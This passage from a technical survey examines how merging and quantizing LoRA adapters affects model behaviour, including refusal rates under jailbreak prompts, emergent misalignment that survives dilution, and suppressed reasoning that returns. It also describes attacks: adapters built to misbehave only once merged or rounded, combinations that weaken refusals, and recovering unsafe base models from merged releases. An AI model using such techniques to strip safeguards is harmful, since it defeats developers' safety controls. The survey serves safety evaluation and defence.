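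Paired tests of ordinary skills give mixed results. *BYOD* (2026) used a large adapter to convert a Llama model to write text by gradual refinement instead of token by token. The adapter brought the model to 8.47 billion weights, and merging returned it to 8.03 billion. With 128 refinement steps, the perplexity of its text (lower means more predictable) was 5.08 before the merge and 4.76 after. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) merged rank-32 reasoning adapters into 9-billion-weight models in BF16 and got the same accuracy as with the adapters kept separate.

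Li and colleagues' Banking77 results showed that merging into 4-bit models is much riskier. In video generation, where small differences build up over repeated steps, the Sol-H3 team (Li, Yu and colleagues) found that a merged BF16 model produced different output from a separate adapter. Their faster way of running the separate adapter produced output that matched the original byte for byte on three 15-second samples.

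### Refusals after rounding

No published study appears to have compared refusals with the same adapter merged and separate, on a BF16, FP8 or 4-bit base. The closest evidence comes from tests of models without adapters before and after quantization.

Kaya gave BF16 and 4-bit versions of the same models 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% in BF16 and 34.8% in 4 bits. On 54 prompts only the BF16 version complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit version did. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply better at recognising harm. Two other models showed no significant shift on the jailbreak prompts.

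The pattern of the rounding error mattered more than its size. When Kaya shuffled the error or replaced it with random noise of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. Applying half of the real error to the Llama model still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, and reversing the error's sign reversed the estimated effect. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no effect on either of the two models Kaya tried it on. So the number of bits alone isn't enough to predict how rounding will affect refusals.

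Larger tests don't agree either on whether quantization raises or lowers refusal rates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates on harmful requests of 88.9% in BF16, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a medical-ethics test fell from 37.3% to 30.7% when the model was quantized to 4 bits, although it kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models did. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) concludes that good quality scores can't replace a direct safety test.

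*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning survives when adapters are merged and then quantized. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter novels, merged the adapters and rounded the result to 4 bits. They scored how closely the model could reproduce the original text, from 0 to 100. The score was 99.7 before unlearning. With one method, it fell to 22.7 after the merge and was 20.3 after quantization, so the forgetting survived. This was not a hard test, however, because the fully fine-tuned versions did not recover the text in 4 bits either. The main advantage of the adapters was that the quantized models kept more of their other knowledge.

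In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) did find forgotten text returning in fully fine-tuned models. After conversion to a 4-bit format called FP4, one version scored 30.2 for reproducing forgotten news articles, compared with 0.09 when training used stochastic rounding. Ordinary BF16 rounding had frozen most of the larger weights, so unlearning mainly changed weights near zero. FP4 has few distinct values near zero, so conversion erased those changes.

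Two conversions might erase a small adapter's updates in the same way. Merging the adapter into BF16 also preserves updates mainly on small weights, and a later conversion to 4 bits could then erase those. Nobody has tested this with an adapter. The effect may be weaker than in Yuan and Yuan's models, because a merge rounds the weights once, while their training rounded them at every step.

### Where the safety behaviour is stored

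If rounding removes much of an update, the merged model usually moves back towards its base. The effect on safety depends on whether the safety behaviour comes from the base or the adapter.

| Situation | Likely result of merging | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The base refuses harmful requests, and a small adapter adds a harmless skill | Some of the skill disappears, and refusals stay close to the base model's | Inference for refusals; Li and colleagues measured the loss of skill in 4 bits |
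| A small adapter adds a safety behaviour that the base lacks | Some or all of the safety behaviour disappears | Gupta and colleagues measured a partial loss for hints in BF16; inference for refusals |
| A small adapter weakens the base model's refusals | Some or all of the harm disappears | Inference |
| A large adapter weakens the base model's refusals | In BF16, most of the harm remains | Inference from the size of the update |
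| An attacker designs an adapter around the rounding | The separate adapter looks safe, but the merged model is harmful | Inference from attacks on quantized models |

**A harmless adapter.** When the base model already has the safety behaviour, losing a harmless update should mostly reduce usefulness. This assumes the base weights don't change. If the operator merges in 16 bits and then quantizes, quantization rounds the base weights too, and refusals may shift as they did in Kaya's tests, even if the adapter has nothing to do with safety.

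Suppose a base model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a small safety adapter lowers this to 5%. If merging erases most of the correction, the released model might comply with 18%, while the developer still measures 5% when testing with the adapter kept separate. The developer may also miss the problem during training. Sandha and colleagues point out that an ordinary adapter's training error can keep falling even when merging it would leave the base weights unchanged.

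If merging erases most of a harmful update, the merged model is safer than the base model running the adapter separately, but merging is not a reliable defence. The adapter file still contains the harmful update, and someone else could run it separately or merge it at higher precision. Larger harmful updates, such as those in Cao's adapters, would probably survive a BF16 merge anyway. *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to restore safety after fine-tuning, but it adjusts the quantization for that purpose rather than relying on ordinary rounding.

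Kaya cites work by Egashira and others, who built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantized. An attacker might be able to design an adapter that similarly misbehaves only after it is merged and rounded, but would need to know how the victim will do both. A reviewer who tested only the separate adapter would miss the attack.

These predictions are only about direction. The measurements on the 120-billion-weight model showed that rounding does not simply scale an update down, so a merged model may differ from both the base and the adapted model in ways that neither model's test results would suggest.

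### Testing the stored model

Safety tests should use the weights that people will run, because no simpler check reliably predicts the result. Kaya found that a model's refusals could change when its likelihood scores barely did. The clinical tests showed the same for accuracy, and weight measurements don't predict the result reliably either. Repeating the tests on the merged file requires one more evaluation.

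Papers differ in whether they test merged or separate adapters. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which describes a model for analysing images, exported its chosen combination of adapters as a BF16 model, then retested it and reported the new scores, because users would run the export. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured misbehaviour with separate adapters, then merged them into the base before training the models to behave well again. The second round of training therefore started from weights that may have differed slightly from those tested. Gupta and colleagues were right to report results for separate adapters, since they wanted to compare training methods, but a company that distributes merged versions of the same adapters would need results for those versions.

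A developer who has tested a separate adapter can reuse the same prompts on the merged model and count the changes in each direction. If a share c of n verdicts changes, the 95% margin on the net shift is at most about

1.96 × √(c/n)

If 5% of verdicts change, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 percentage points for 100 prompts, 2.2 for 400 and 0.75 for 3,406. A test with 100 prompts could easily miss a shift as large as most of those in the RMCT table. Comparing two runs that both keep the adapter separate and differ only in batch size would show how many changes to expect from numerical noise.

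The test should also run on the serving software and hardware that the operator will use. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the type or number of chips, or the batch size, could change a model's answers under greedy decoding, even with the same BF16 weights. An operator who serves the adapter separately should test it loaded separately in the real server. If somebody later converts the merged BF16 model to 4 bits for use on laptops, the converted file needs its own safety test.

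## Tests of several adapters merged together

People often want more than one adapter at a time. A company may need its own writing style, medical vocabulary and stricter refusals in the same model, and some customers of Alibaba's image service applied two or three adapters to a single picture. Merging n adapters into one base model gives each adapted layer the weights

W + λ₁s₁B₁A₁ + … + λₙsₙBₙAₙ = W + Σ λᵢsᵢBᵢAᵢ

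where λᵢ is the strength chosen for adapter i. Even if every adapter has passed a safety test, their sum is a new model that nobody has tested.

### Why separate tests do not settle the sum

The updates add exactly in the weights, but their effects on behaviour do not. Suppose adapter P changes one layer by Δ₁ and adapter Q changes the next layer by Δ₂. Ignoring everything that happens between the two layers, the output is

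(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Δ₁x + Δ₂W₁x + Δ₂Δ₁x

Testing P alone covers the term W₂Δ₁x, and testing Q alone covers Δ₂W₁x. The term Δ₂Δ₁x, in which Q's update acts on the output of P's update, appears only when both adapters are present. Real models have dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so many more such interactions are possible.

Refusals can fail even when the adapters' effects simply add together. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0, a harmful request scores 5, and each of three adapters lowers the score by 2. Any one adapter leaves the score at 3 and any two leave it at 1, so the model still refuses in tests of every adapter and every pair. With all three merged, the score falls to −1 and the model answers.

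Testing every combination is impractical because n adapters have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty adapters have 1,048,555 subsets of two or more, which would take about two years to test at one minute each. If each adapter can also run at half strength, there are about 3.5 billion settings. A company can avoid the problem by approving a few fixed mixtures and testing those, but the maintainers of a public collection can't control what people combine after downloading.

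### Interference between ordinary skills

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. They measured some of the adapters alone on the GSM8K mathematics problems, then merged all four into the base model at full strength. The base model solved 70.7% of the problems and the merged model 60.3%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the score fell from 62.8% to 44.5%, although the code adapter alone had lowered it by only 3 points.

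Much of the GSM8K loss already appeared when the adapters were tested singly. The mathematics adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general one by 5.3, while the medical one raised it by 1.6, within the margin of error. Adding these changes together predicts a score of 62.3%, close to the actual 60.3%. The sum leaves out the code adapter, which Aharon and colleagues describe as neutral on this test without giving a figure. The same method works less well for two adapters on a Mistral model, where it predicts 39.4% but the merged model scored higher, at 44.7%. The separate scores are therefore a rough guide at best to the merged model's score.

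Halving every adapter's strength brought the Llama model back to 70.5% on GSM8K and 56.1% on HumanEval. This is a modest result, because none of the adapters had clearly improved either score and shrinking them mostly restores the base model. When Aharon and colleagues included one adapter trained for a different version of Llama, the merged model's GSM8K loss roughly doubled, which is a reason to check where public adapters come from.

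Interference tends to grow with the number of adapters. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), each adapter stored the contents of one document, and answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even though every one was needed to answer the question. In a test of sixteen image-recognition adapters in *Compress then Merge* (2026), the best existing method that produced a single adapter scored 72.45 on a normalised scale, compared with 71.80 for the base model without adapters.

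The obvious measures don't seem to predict which adapters will clash. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports on 200 pairs of document adapters merged with TIES, a method that drops small entries and resolves disagreements about sign before adding. Neither the difference in topic nor the distance between the updates correlated usefully with the change in accuracy. Size was no better a guide in Aharon's small sample, where the mathematics adapter's update had about fifteen times the norm of the general adapter's but did slightly less damage on GSM8K.

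### What happens to a safety adapter in a mixture

Merging may affect safety adapters more than most. *LoRI* (2025) merged adapters for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety, and found that ordinary LoRA adapters lost the most performance on code and safety. The paper proposes an adapter that interferes less with others, but it has to be trained that way from the start, so the method can't be applied to adapters people have already published.

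Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define the loss as a share of what the adapter had contributed:

retention = (merged − base) / (adapter alone − base)

If the base model refuses 60% of harmful requests, the safety adapter raises this to 90%, and the merged model refuses 75%, then the merged model keeps 15 of the 30 percentage points the adapter added, a retention of 50%. Reporting only the 75% refusal rate would be accurate but would not show that half of the adapter's contribution was lost.

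They also argue for reporting the lowest retention of any adapter in a mixture alongside the average. If four adapters have 95% retention and a safety adapter has 40%, the average is 84%, which looks acceptable. In their results for five adapters, direct averaging gave a mean retention of 70.5%, but only 58.3% for safety. These figures illustrate the argument but are poor evidence for it, because they come from a simulator and small pilot runs, and the simulator's designers chose how much the adapters would conflict.

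Their proposed predictor, MergeProbe, examines an adapter after 10% of its training. It compares the adapter's weights, gradients and internal activations with those of the others, and recommends merging, reweighting, removing the conflicting parts, or keeping the adapter separate. Tang and colleagues describe a refusal adapter and a mathematics adapter whose updates are nearly orthogonal, so comparing their weights reveals no conflict, even though merging them weakens refusals. That agrees with the measurements in *Mostly Reading*, but it has not yet been shown whether gradients and activations predict any better on real adapters. MergeProbe also estimates retention for whole sets, since three adapters may conflict even when every pair scores well.

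Refusal isn't always the behavior that merging damages. Choudhary and Chaudhary (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. With all four merging methods they tried, the merged model still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but its accuracy at classifying harm was at most 12.9%. Measuring only refusals would have missed this failure. The two updates were almost orthogonal here too, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. The refusal update was larger in every layer, and Choudhary and Chaudhary think this is why it dominated.

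These losses are accidental. Ding showed in March 2026 that someone can also deliberately build adapters that are harmless alone but weaken a model's refusals when combined.

### Traits that nobody trained

Fine-tuning can give a model traits that its training examples did not target. For example, training on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) examines whether such traits survive merging as well as the trained ones do.

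The tests used two families of public adapters. Adapters in the first family were trained on bad medical or financial advice, for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Their trained trait is bad advice in the adapter's own field, and their untrained trait is misalignment on general questions. The second family consists of activation oracles, which let a model answer questions about another model's internal activations. Developers trained the oracles on tasks such as classifying activations, but they can also sometimes recover a secret word that the other model has learned to hide.

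To dilute an adapter, Zhou and Rodolà mixed its update with another one:

Δ(λ) = (1 − λ)Δ_adapter + λΔ_other

In these tests, the second update was usually scaled to the same norm as the first. Retention is again the share of the original effect that remains, after subtracting the base model's score from the scores before and after merging. If the base model scores 50% on a two-choice test by guessing, a drop from 90% to 70% is 50% retention.

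The table shows how much general misalignment remained in the bad-medical-advice models. Where the second adapter was also misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of the two adapters' individual misalignment rates.

| Share of the second adapter (λ) | Qwen, second also misaligned | Qwen, second harmless | Llama, second also misaligned | Llama, second harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
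| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

The behaviour of a merged model depends heavily on which adapters are combined. When a misaligned adapter is merged in equal parts with a harmless one, half of the misaligned update remains in the weights, but nearly all of the general misalignment disappears. When the second adapter is instead trained on bad financial advice, the two adapters have different trained traits but share the general misalignment, which remains almost intact after merging.

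The trained trait faded more slowly than general misalignment. At λ = 0.4, the Qwen model kept 37% of its bad medical advice and only 10% of its general misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà tested four misaligned adapters at seven mixing weights each. The trained trait survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 cases, and general misalignment never did. Two further harmless adapters gave the same pattern on Llama.

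They explain this by proposing that an update stores the trained trait more redundantly than the untrained one. When they deleted a random quarter of the entries in the Qwen update, without adding a second adapter, 67% of the trained trait and 48% of the untrained trait remained. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 86% of the trained trait and 74% of the untrained trait, so neither depends mainly on the many small entries.

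This makes a diluted harmful adapter hard to judge. If someone merges a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and then asks the model general questions, they may find nothing wrong even though it still gives dangerous medical advice. The test has to include the field the adapter was trained on, which someone unfamiliar with the adapter may not know.

Desirable safety behaviour might fade in the same order. When Gupta and colleagues merged RMCT adapters, the effect on the type of hint used in training also weakened less than the effect on other types. That loss probably came from rounding, and the resemblance may be a coincidence. Still, it would be worth testing whether a diluted refusal adapter first stops working on requests unlike its training examples.

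The experiment has important limits. A language model judged the answers, though a second model and a human annotator mostly agreed with it. Raising one adapter's share in the formula always lowers the other's, so the results don't apply directly to adapters added at full strength. Reducing an adapter's strength without adding another gave a similar pattern, which suggests that lower strength accounts for much of the effect. When the researchers skipped the norm matching and used a strongly aligned retrieval adapter, a 10% share of it removed both kinds of misalignment.

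Merging the oracles failed to build a new ability. An oracle trained on two tasks together found 23.7% of the secret words, while oracles trained on either task alone found at most 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles found between 6.2% and 12.6%. On the Qwen model, the best weighted sum of their updates reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained update, measured by squared norm. The remainder alone found no words, but gradually adding it back restored the full ability. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that a weighted merge can't create such an ability. That conclusion is reasonable for these oracles, but Ding's result shows that it can't be relied on for harmful traits in general.

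### Suppressed reasoning that comes back

Merging can also undo a habit that one of the adapters was meant to instil. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. One continued pretraining on medical text, and the other was trained to follow instructions, including an instruction to give only the final answer. Zou then merged them as

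W + αΔ_medical + (1 − α)Δ_instruction

for six values of α from 0 to 1. The leakage rate is the percentage of answers that contain any sign of visible reasoning, such as a reasoning tag, "Step 1:" or "let's think". As the share of the medical adapter grew, reasoning reappeared in spite of the instruction adapter and an explicit ban in the prompt, and the model followed other instructions less well.

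Zou reports that merging increased leakage by a factor of 3 to 15, but this range comes from comparing α = 1 with the instruction adapter alone. At α = 1 the instruction adapter has a weight of zero, so neither side of the comparison is a mixture. The detailed results for eight model families also come from models without adapters. The evidence that a mixture restores suppressed reasoning is therefore mostly the trend across α, for which Zou gives no table.

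The proposed explanation is geometric. Zou compared the models' activations under a prompt that allowed reasoning and one that forbade it. The activations were almost identical in the early layers and diverged in the last six to ten, mostly along a single direction. The medical update was larger than the instruction update throughout and pointed in a different direction, so adding it could push the activations in those late layers back towards visible reasoning.

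To test whether such a direction matters, Zou removed it from the model's output scores, the numbers that determine which token comes next. If z holds these scores and u is the direction, the new scores are

z′ = z − γ(uᵀz)u

where γ sets how strongly to suppress it. In one DeepSeek reasoning model, this cut violations of the answer-only rule from over 80% to under 35%. The direction clearly influences visible reasoning, but that model had no adapters attached, so the experiment can't confirm that merging works through the same direction.

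Dilution would explain the trend more simply. At α = 0.6, the instruction adapter runs at 40% of its strength and may be too weak to suppress the reasoning, whatever the other adapter does. Running the instruction adapter alone at 40% would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, an operator who needs a behaviour to stay suppressed should test for it at the exact merge weights chosen.

### Adapters built to fail in a mixture

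An adapter's owner may not want other people to combine it with anything. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* proposes a training method, TRAP², that makes an adapter work at full strength and fail at any other. If L(s) is the model's error with the update multiplied by s, training minimises

L(1) − λ · average of w(s)L(s)

over values of s away from 1. Here λ sets how much the protection counts relative to normal accuracy, and w(s) is 1/s, which compensates for the weaker training signal from a shrunken update. The first term makes the adapter accurate when used as intended, and the minus sign rewards errors at every other strength. Averaging N adapters multiplies each by 1/N, which moves a protected adapter into the range where it fails.

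The main tests used versions of CLIP, an image-recognition model, with adapters for eight tasks. The merges in the table are plain weighted sums, and the person merging could choose the best common weight from 0.1 to 10. All figures are average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Version of CLIP | No adapter | Protected adapters, each alone | Eight merged, none protected | Eight merged, one protected |
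|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42.5% | 88.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 60.6% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 54.6% | 90.7% | 49.2% | 14.7% |

One protected adapter therefore ruined the other seven too. More elaborate merging methods did better, but none brought a mixture with a protected adapter up to the level of the bare model. Further training on data from the tasks raised the ViT-B/32 mixture to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% without protection. The method also worked with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of arithmetic problems, where mixing a protected adapter with another made accuracy collapse over a wide range of mixing weights. Protection makes each training step take 1.72 times as long, and the owner has to tune λ for every dataset.

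This protection may discourage people from making unauthorised mixtures, but it doesn't make the mixtures safe. The tests measured accuracy, and a mixture that can no longer recognise traffic signs or do arithmetic may still comply with harmful requests. Someone could also sabotage other people's mixtures by publishing a protected adapter without saying that it is protected.

Farn and colleagues tested running an adapter at about half strength to preserve the base model's refusals. This precaution also won't work with protected adapters, because they are designed to break at half strength. Merging a protected adapter alone at full strength should be fine in exact arithmetic, but it is not known whether the adapter still works when rounding removes part of its update.

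### The same sum without merging

A server can also keep several adapters separate and apply them together:

Wx + Σ λᵢsᵢBᵢ(Aᵢx) = (W + Σ λᵢsᵢBᵢAᵢ)x

Apart from rounding, running several separate adapters at once gives the same output as a merged model with the same weights. Interference between skills, the fading of misalignment in a linear mixture, the return of suppressed reasoning and the collapse of protected adapters should therefore all occur with separate adapters too. Keeping the files apart doesn't protect a refusal adapter from the others while they are all switched on. Serving many adapters from one base model is different because each request normally uses only its own adapter, so the updates aren't combined.

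Some results do depend on the merging method. TIES changes the updates before adding them, so the merged model differs from one with the original adapters attached at run time. In Zhou and Rodolà's comparison on Qwen, with a 10% share of a harmless adapter, 85% of the general misalignment remained after a linear merge and 48% after TIES. Averaging the A and B matrices separately produces yet another model, because it introduces untrained cross products, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* points out. Safety results for one of these methods don't carry over to the others.

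Run-time mixing also allows combinations that a merged file can't provide. The method in *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects up to twenty adapters for each input and weights them by apparent relevance, so unrelated adapters get almost no weight. The paper reports stable performance and little sign of destructive interference. But because the weights vary from one prompt to the next, an operator can no longer test a short list of approved mixtures. A safety test has to run with the selection switched on, and its harmful requests should cover the same range of topics as the adapters, since a request's topic helps determine which adapters are active.

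## Recovery experiments: when a merge can be undone

An operator who finds a fault in a merged model will usually want the earlier model back. Whether anyone can undo the merge depends on which files they hold. Hu and colleagues proposed splitting the merged matrix back into W and its update as a quick way to switch tasks, for operators who still have the adapter. Developers commonly treat undoing a merge as impossible, and *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) describes an implicit assumption that nobody can make this split. That paper is about outsiders who have neither the adapter nor the base model.

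| Files available | What they allow | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base and merged model | Recovering the update as it survived rounding | The original A and B, and anything the merge rounded away |
| Merged model and adapter | Recovering the base almost exactly | Certainty about every last weight |
| Merged model only | Nothing definite | The base and the update |
| Several merged models with the same unknown base | Often, recovering a close copy of the base | The original A and B |

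### Recovering the adapter from the base

Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights gives the update. In the earlier rank-1 example, the merged matrix had rows (2.5, −0.5) and (2, 2), and the base had rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their difference has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). The second row is twice the first, so the difference equals the column (1, 2) times the row (0.5, −0.5), and those two thin matrices work as an adapter.

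For a large matrix, a singular value decomposition does the same job. It expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The first r pieces add up to the rank-r matrix closest to the original. Without rounding, the difference left by a rank-16 adapter would have at most sixteen such pieces.

The result is a working adapter, but not the original one. The original in this example had A = (1, −1) and a scaling factor of 0.5, but how the product's size was divided between s, B and A can't be determined from the product alone. More generally, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for every invertible r × r matrix M. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use this property to hide traces of how they made their adapters, by rotating them at random. A rebuilt adapter can be swapped, scaled and switched off like the original, but it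 won't match the original file byte for byte, and further training may go differently because the gradient for A depends on B.

The method even works tolerably on updates that were never low-rank. *Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) applied it to eight fully fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a small language model. Keeping 16 pieces per matrix gave an average score of 83.8 on eight language tasks, and keeping 128 gave 85.3.

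Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights recovers only the changes that the merged file contains. In Abacus.AI's merge, rounding left nearly all the adapted weights unchanged, so the difference for those weights would be zero. If rounding also weakened the RMCT adapters, as *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* suggests, subtraction would give the weakened update. That is enough for a reviewer who wants to know what the merged model does, but it would not restore the trained adapter for a developer who has lost it.

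With both the base and fine-tuned weights, an operator can also undo part of an update. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base as a low-rank part that encodes the task and a remainder that resembles random noise. It uses this split to recover damaged abilities without retraining.

### Recovering the base from the adapter

An operator who has the merged model and the adapter can try to undo the merge by computing W′ − sBA and rounding the result to the base model's number format. PEFT's manual page says that `unmerge_adapter` returns the base model, but there are a few exceptions that the page doesn't mention.

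BF16 values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, and those just above 1 are 1/128 apart. Suppose a base weight is 0.99609375, or 255/256, and the update is 0.006. The sum is 1.00209375, which rounds to 1.0. Subtracting the update then gives 0.994, which rounds to 0.9921875, one step below the original weight.

A better subtraction method would not help, because rounding can turn different base weights into the same stored number. A base weight of 0.9921875 plus the same update is 0.9981875, which also rounds to 1.0. No later calculation can determine the original base weight from only the stored 1.0 and the update.

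Still, such failures should be rare in BF16. Where the rounding step is constant, rounding changes the merged weight W + sBA by at most half a step. Subtracting sBA then gives a number within half a step of W, which rounds back to W. This works even when the merge erased the update, because rounding then erases the subtraction too. The method can fail only around powers of two, where the step changes size. For an update about 1% as large as the weights, errors should affect well under 1% of the weights, each by a single step.

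Those errors could matter more on a server that repeatedly merges and subtracts adapters, as dLoRA does. Each merge starts from the weights left by the last subtraction, so errors can build up until the operator reloads a clean copy of the base model.

A wrong scaling factor does far more damage than rounding. An operator who merged an adapter at half strength has to subtract it at half strength too. Subtracting the whole update would leave W − ½sBA, the base with half the adapter applied in reverse. The adapter file does not record the strength used for a later merge, and the resulting model would load without an error.

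### Rolling back a 4-bit merge

Li and colleagues tested rollback on their NVFP4 Llama model. A Scale-QLoRA merge had changed 4.7% of its scale bytes and none of its 4-bit codes. Subtracting the scale changes restored all 6.0 GB of the base model byte for byte.

Recovering the original scales exactly required subtracting the change between the rounded scales. Subtracting the change as trained, before rounding, left 0.61% of the scale bytes wrong. The same method would fix the BF16 example, where the stored weight went from 0.99609375 to 1.0. Subtracting the actual change of 0.00390625, instead of the unrounded 0.006, restores the original weight. The rounded changes take more space, however, because they can't be stored as two thin matrices. For Scale-QLoRA, the record takes 1.7 GB.

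For comparison, Li and colleagues merged an adapter with merge-aware training, which changes the weights themselves. This rewrote 7.4% of the packed code bytes, each of which holds two codes. They conclude that nobody could reconstruct the base from the merged file, because requantization maps different weights to the same code. With a block scale of 0.01, for instance, an update of 0.009 turns 0.03 into 0.039, an update of 0.001 turns 0.04 into 0.041, and both results round to 0.04.

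That is a sound argument against exact recovery, but it does not show how much of the base is lost. They give no result for subtracting the adapter from the merged weights and rounding again, which might restore many of the codes. They acknowledge that the operator can undo either kind of merge exactly by keeping the base and the small adapter. Scale-QLoRA's advantage is that the operator can discard the base if they keep the 1.7 GB record.

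### The merged model alone

A single merged matrix W′ is not enough to determine its base. Subtracting any low-rank update M from W′ gives a candidate base, and nothing in the file shows which candidate is correct.

However, people with only a merged file can often identify the base model, because adapters usually leave some of its weights untouched, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors. They can compare those weights with public models, download the matching base and subtract it from the merged weights. The base is hidden only if its developer never published it. Until 2024, developers had some reason to think that merging protected an unpublished base.

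### Several models from one hidden base

Horwitz and colleagues showed that several merged models can together reveal a base that none of them reveals alone. They call their method Spectral DeTuning. It assumes that merged model number i has the weights

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

in each adapted layer, where W is the same unknown matrix every time and each Mᵢ has low rank. The method looks for a single W that leaves only low-rank differences from all the models.

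A simplified case shows why having more merged models makes the base easier to recover. Suppose each of three adapters changes just one entry of the matrix, and each changes a different one. With one merged file, the altered entry looks like any other. Two files disagree in two places, but there is no way to tell which file has the original value. With three files, two agree on the base's value wherever there is a difference. Real adapters change nearly every entry, so a majority vote fails. But each adapter changes the matrix along only a few directions, so the part that all the files share can still be distinguished.

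The adapters' low rank can also be used to identify which merged models share a base model. Subtracting one merged model from another with the same base cancels W and leaves M₁ − M₂, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. When Horwitz and colleagues added a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group based on version 1.5, they could identify it because its difference from the others had full rank.

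The researchers tested the method on public models so they could compare each recovered base with the real one. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from Civitai, a public collection, and the researchers trained the others. The table shows the typical error per weight, calculated from the researchers' averages. The starting error is the distance between one merged model and the true base.

| Base model | Merged models used | Adapter rank | Error at the start | Error after recovery |
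|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classification) | 5 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generation) | 5 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, instruction tuning | 12 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These averages use logarithms, so a few badly recovered layers hardly affect them, but the recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of visual difference, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion model were 0.009 from the base model's images, while those from the merged models were 0.514 away. The recovered Mistral models gave answers close to the original's on 100 prompts, although the results varied considerably with the choice of merged models. Recovery needs no training data and doesn't require running the model. It took less than five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of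 desktop graphics cards.

For weights around 0.02, the BF16 rounding step is about 10⁻⁴, much larger than any of the errors after recovery. The merged weights in these experiments must therefore have had higher precision than BF16. Rounding each merged model to BF16 would add small differences that are not low-rank, and the published results don't show how well the method works with them. It might still work well if the base weights were originally in BF16, because any estimate within half a rounding step would round to the correct value.

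Higher ranks are a clearer obstacle. In one set of tests with five ViT models, the typical error rose from about 10⁻⁸ at rank 8 to 4 × 10⁻³ at rank 32, where the original weights were barely recovered. The method also applies only to low-rank updates. Horwitz and colleagues leave open how to recover the base of fully fine-tuned models, which is probably the hardest case.

### What merging can hide

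If a developer keeps a pretrained model secret, adds safety training with adapters, and publishes only merged versions, Spectral DeTuning may be able to recover the unsafe pretrained model. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer who had published several versions of a foundation model with LoRA safety training, so they were warning about a combination of two existing trends.

For an attacker who only wants a compliant model, recovering the earlier weights is more roundabout than the ten-example fine-tuning in *RefusalGuard*. Recovery could be more valuable if the adapter had removed knowledge. Abitante and colleagues merged unlearning adapters into a model, and a developer might do the same to remove dangerous knowledge. If the developer released several versions, each merged with its own unlearning adapter, someone might be able to recover the model that still had the knowledge.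 The recovery experiments did not include unlearning.

The order of training should affect which model can be recovered. If the developer trains one safety adapter, merges it, and only then trains the different versions on top, the matrix that all the versions share includes the safety training. Comparing the versions then recovers only the safety-tuned model, not the model that preceded it. In the Mistral experiments, by contrast, every version had its own separately trained adapter.

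Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and they pointed out that a developer can't take back models that people have already downloaded. In May 2026, Ahn and colleagues proposed a defence for models that run on phones. Before shipping a model, they remove the four largest rank-1 pieces from each protected weight matrix. This ruins the model, and it raised Llama 3's perplexity by 8,793. They put the missing pieces into the adapters and store the most important part of each adapter as a key in the phone's secure hardware. During the computation, the phone uses the key to add everything back, and the outputs match the original model's.

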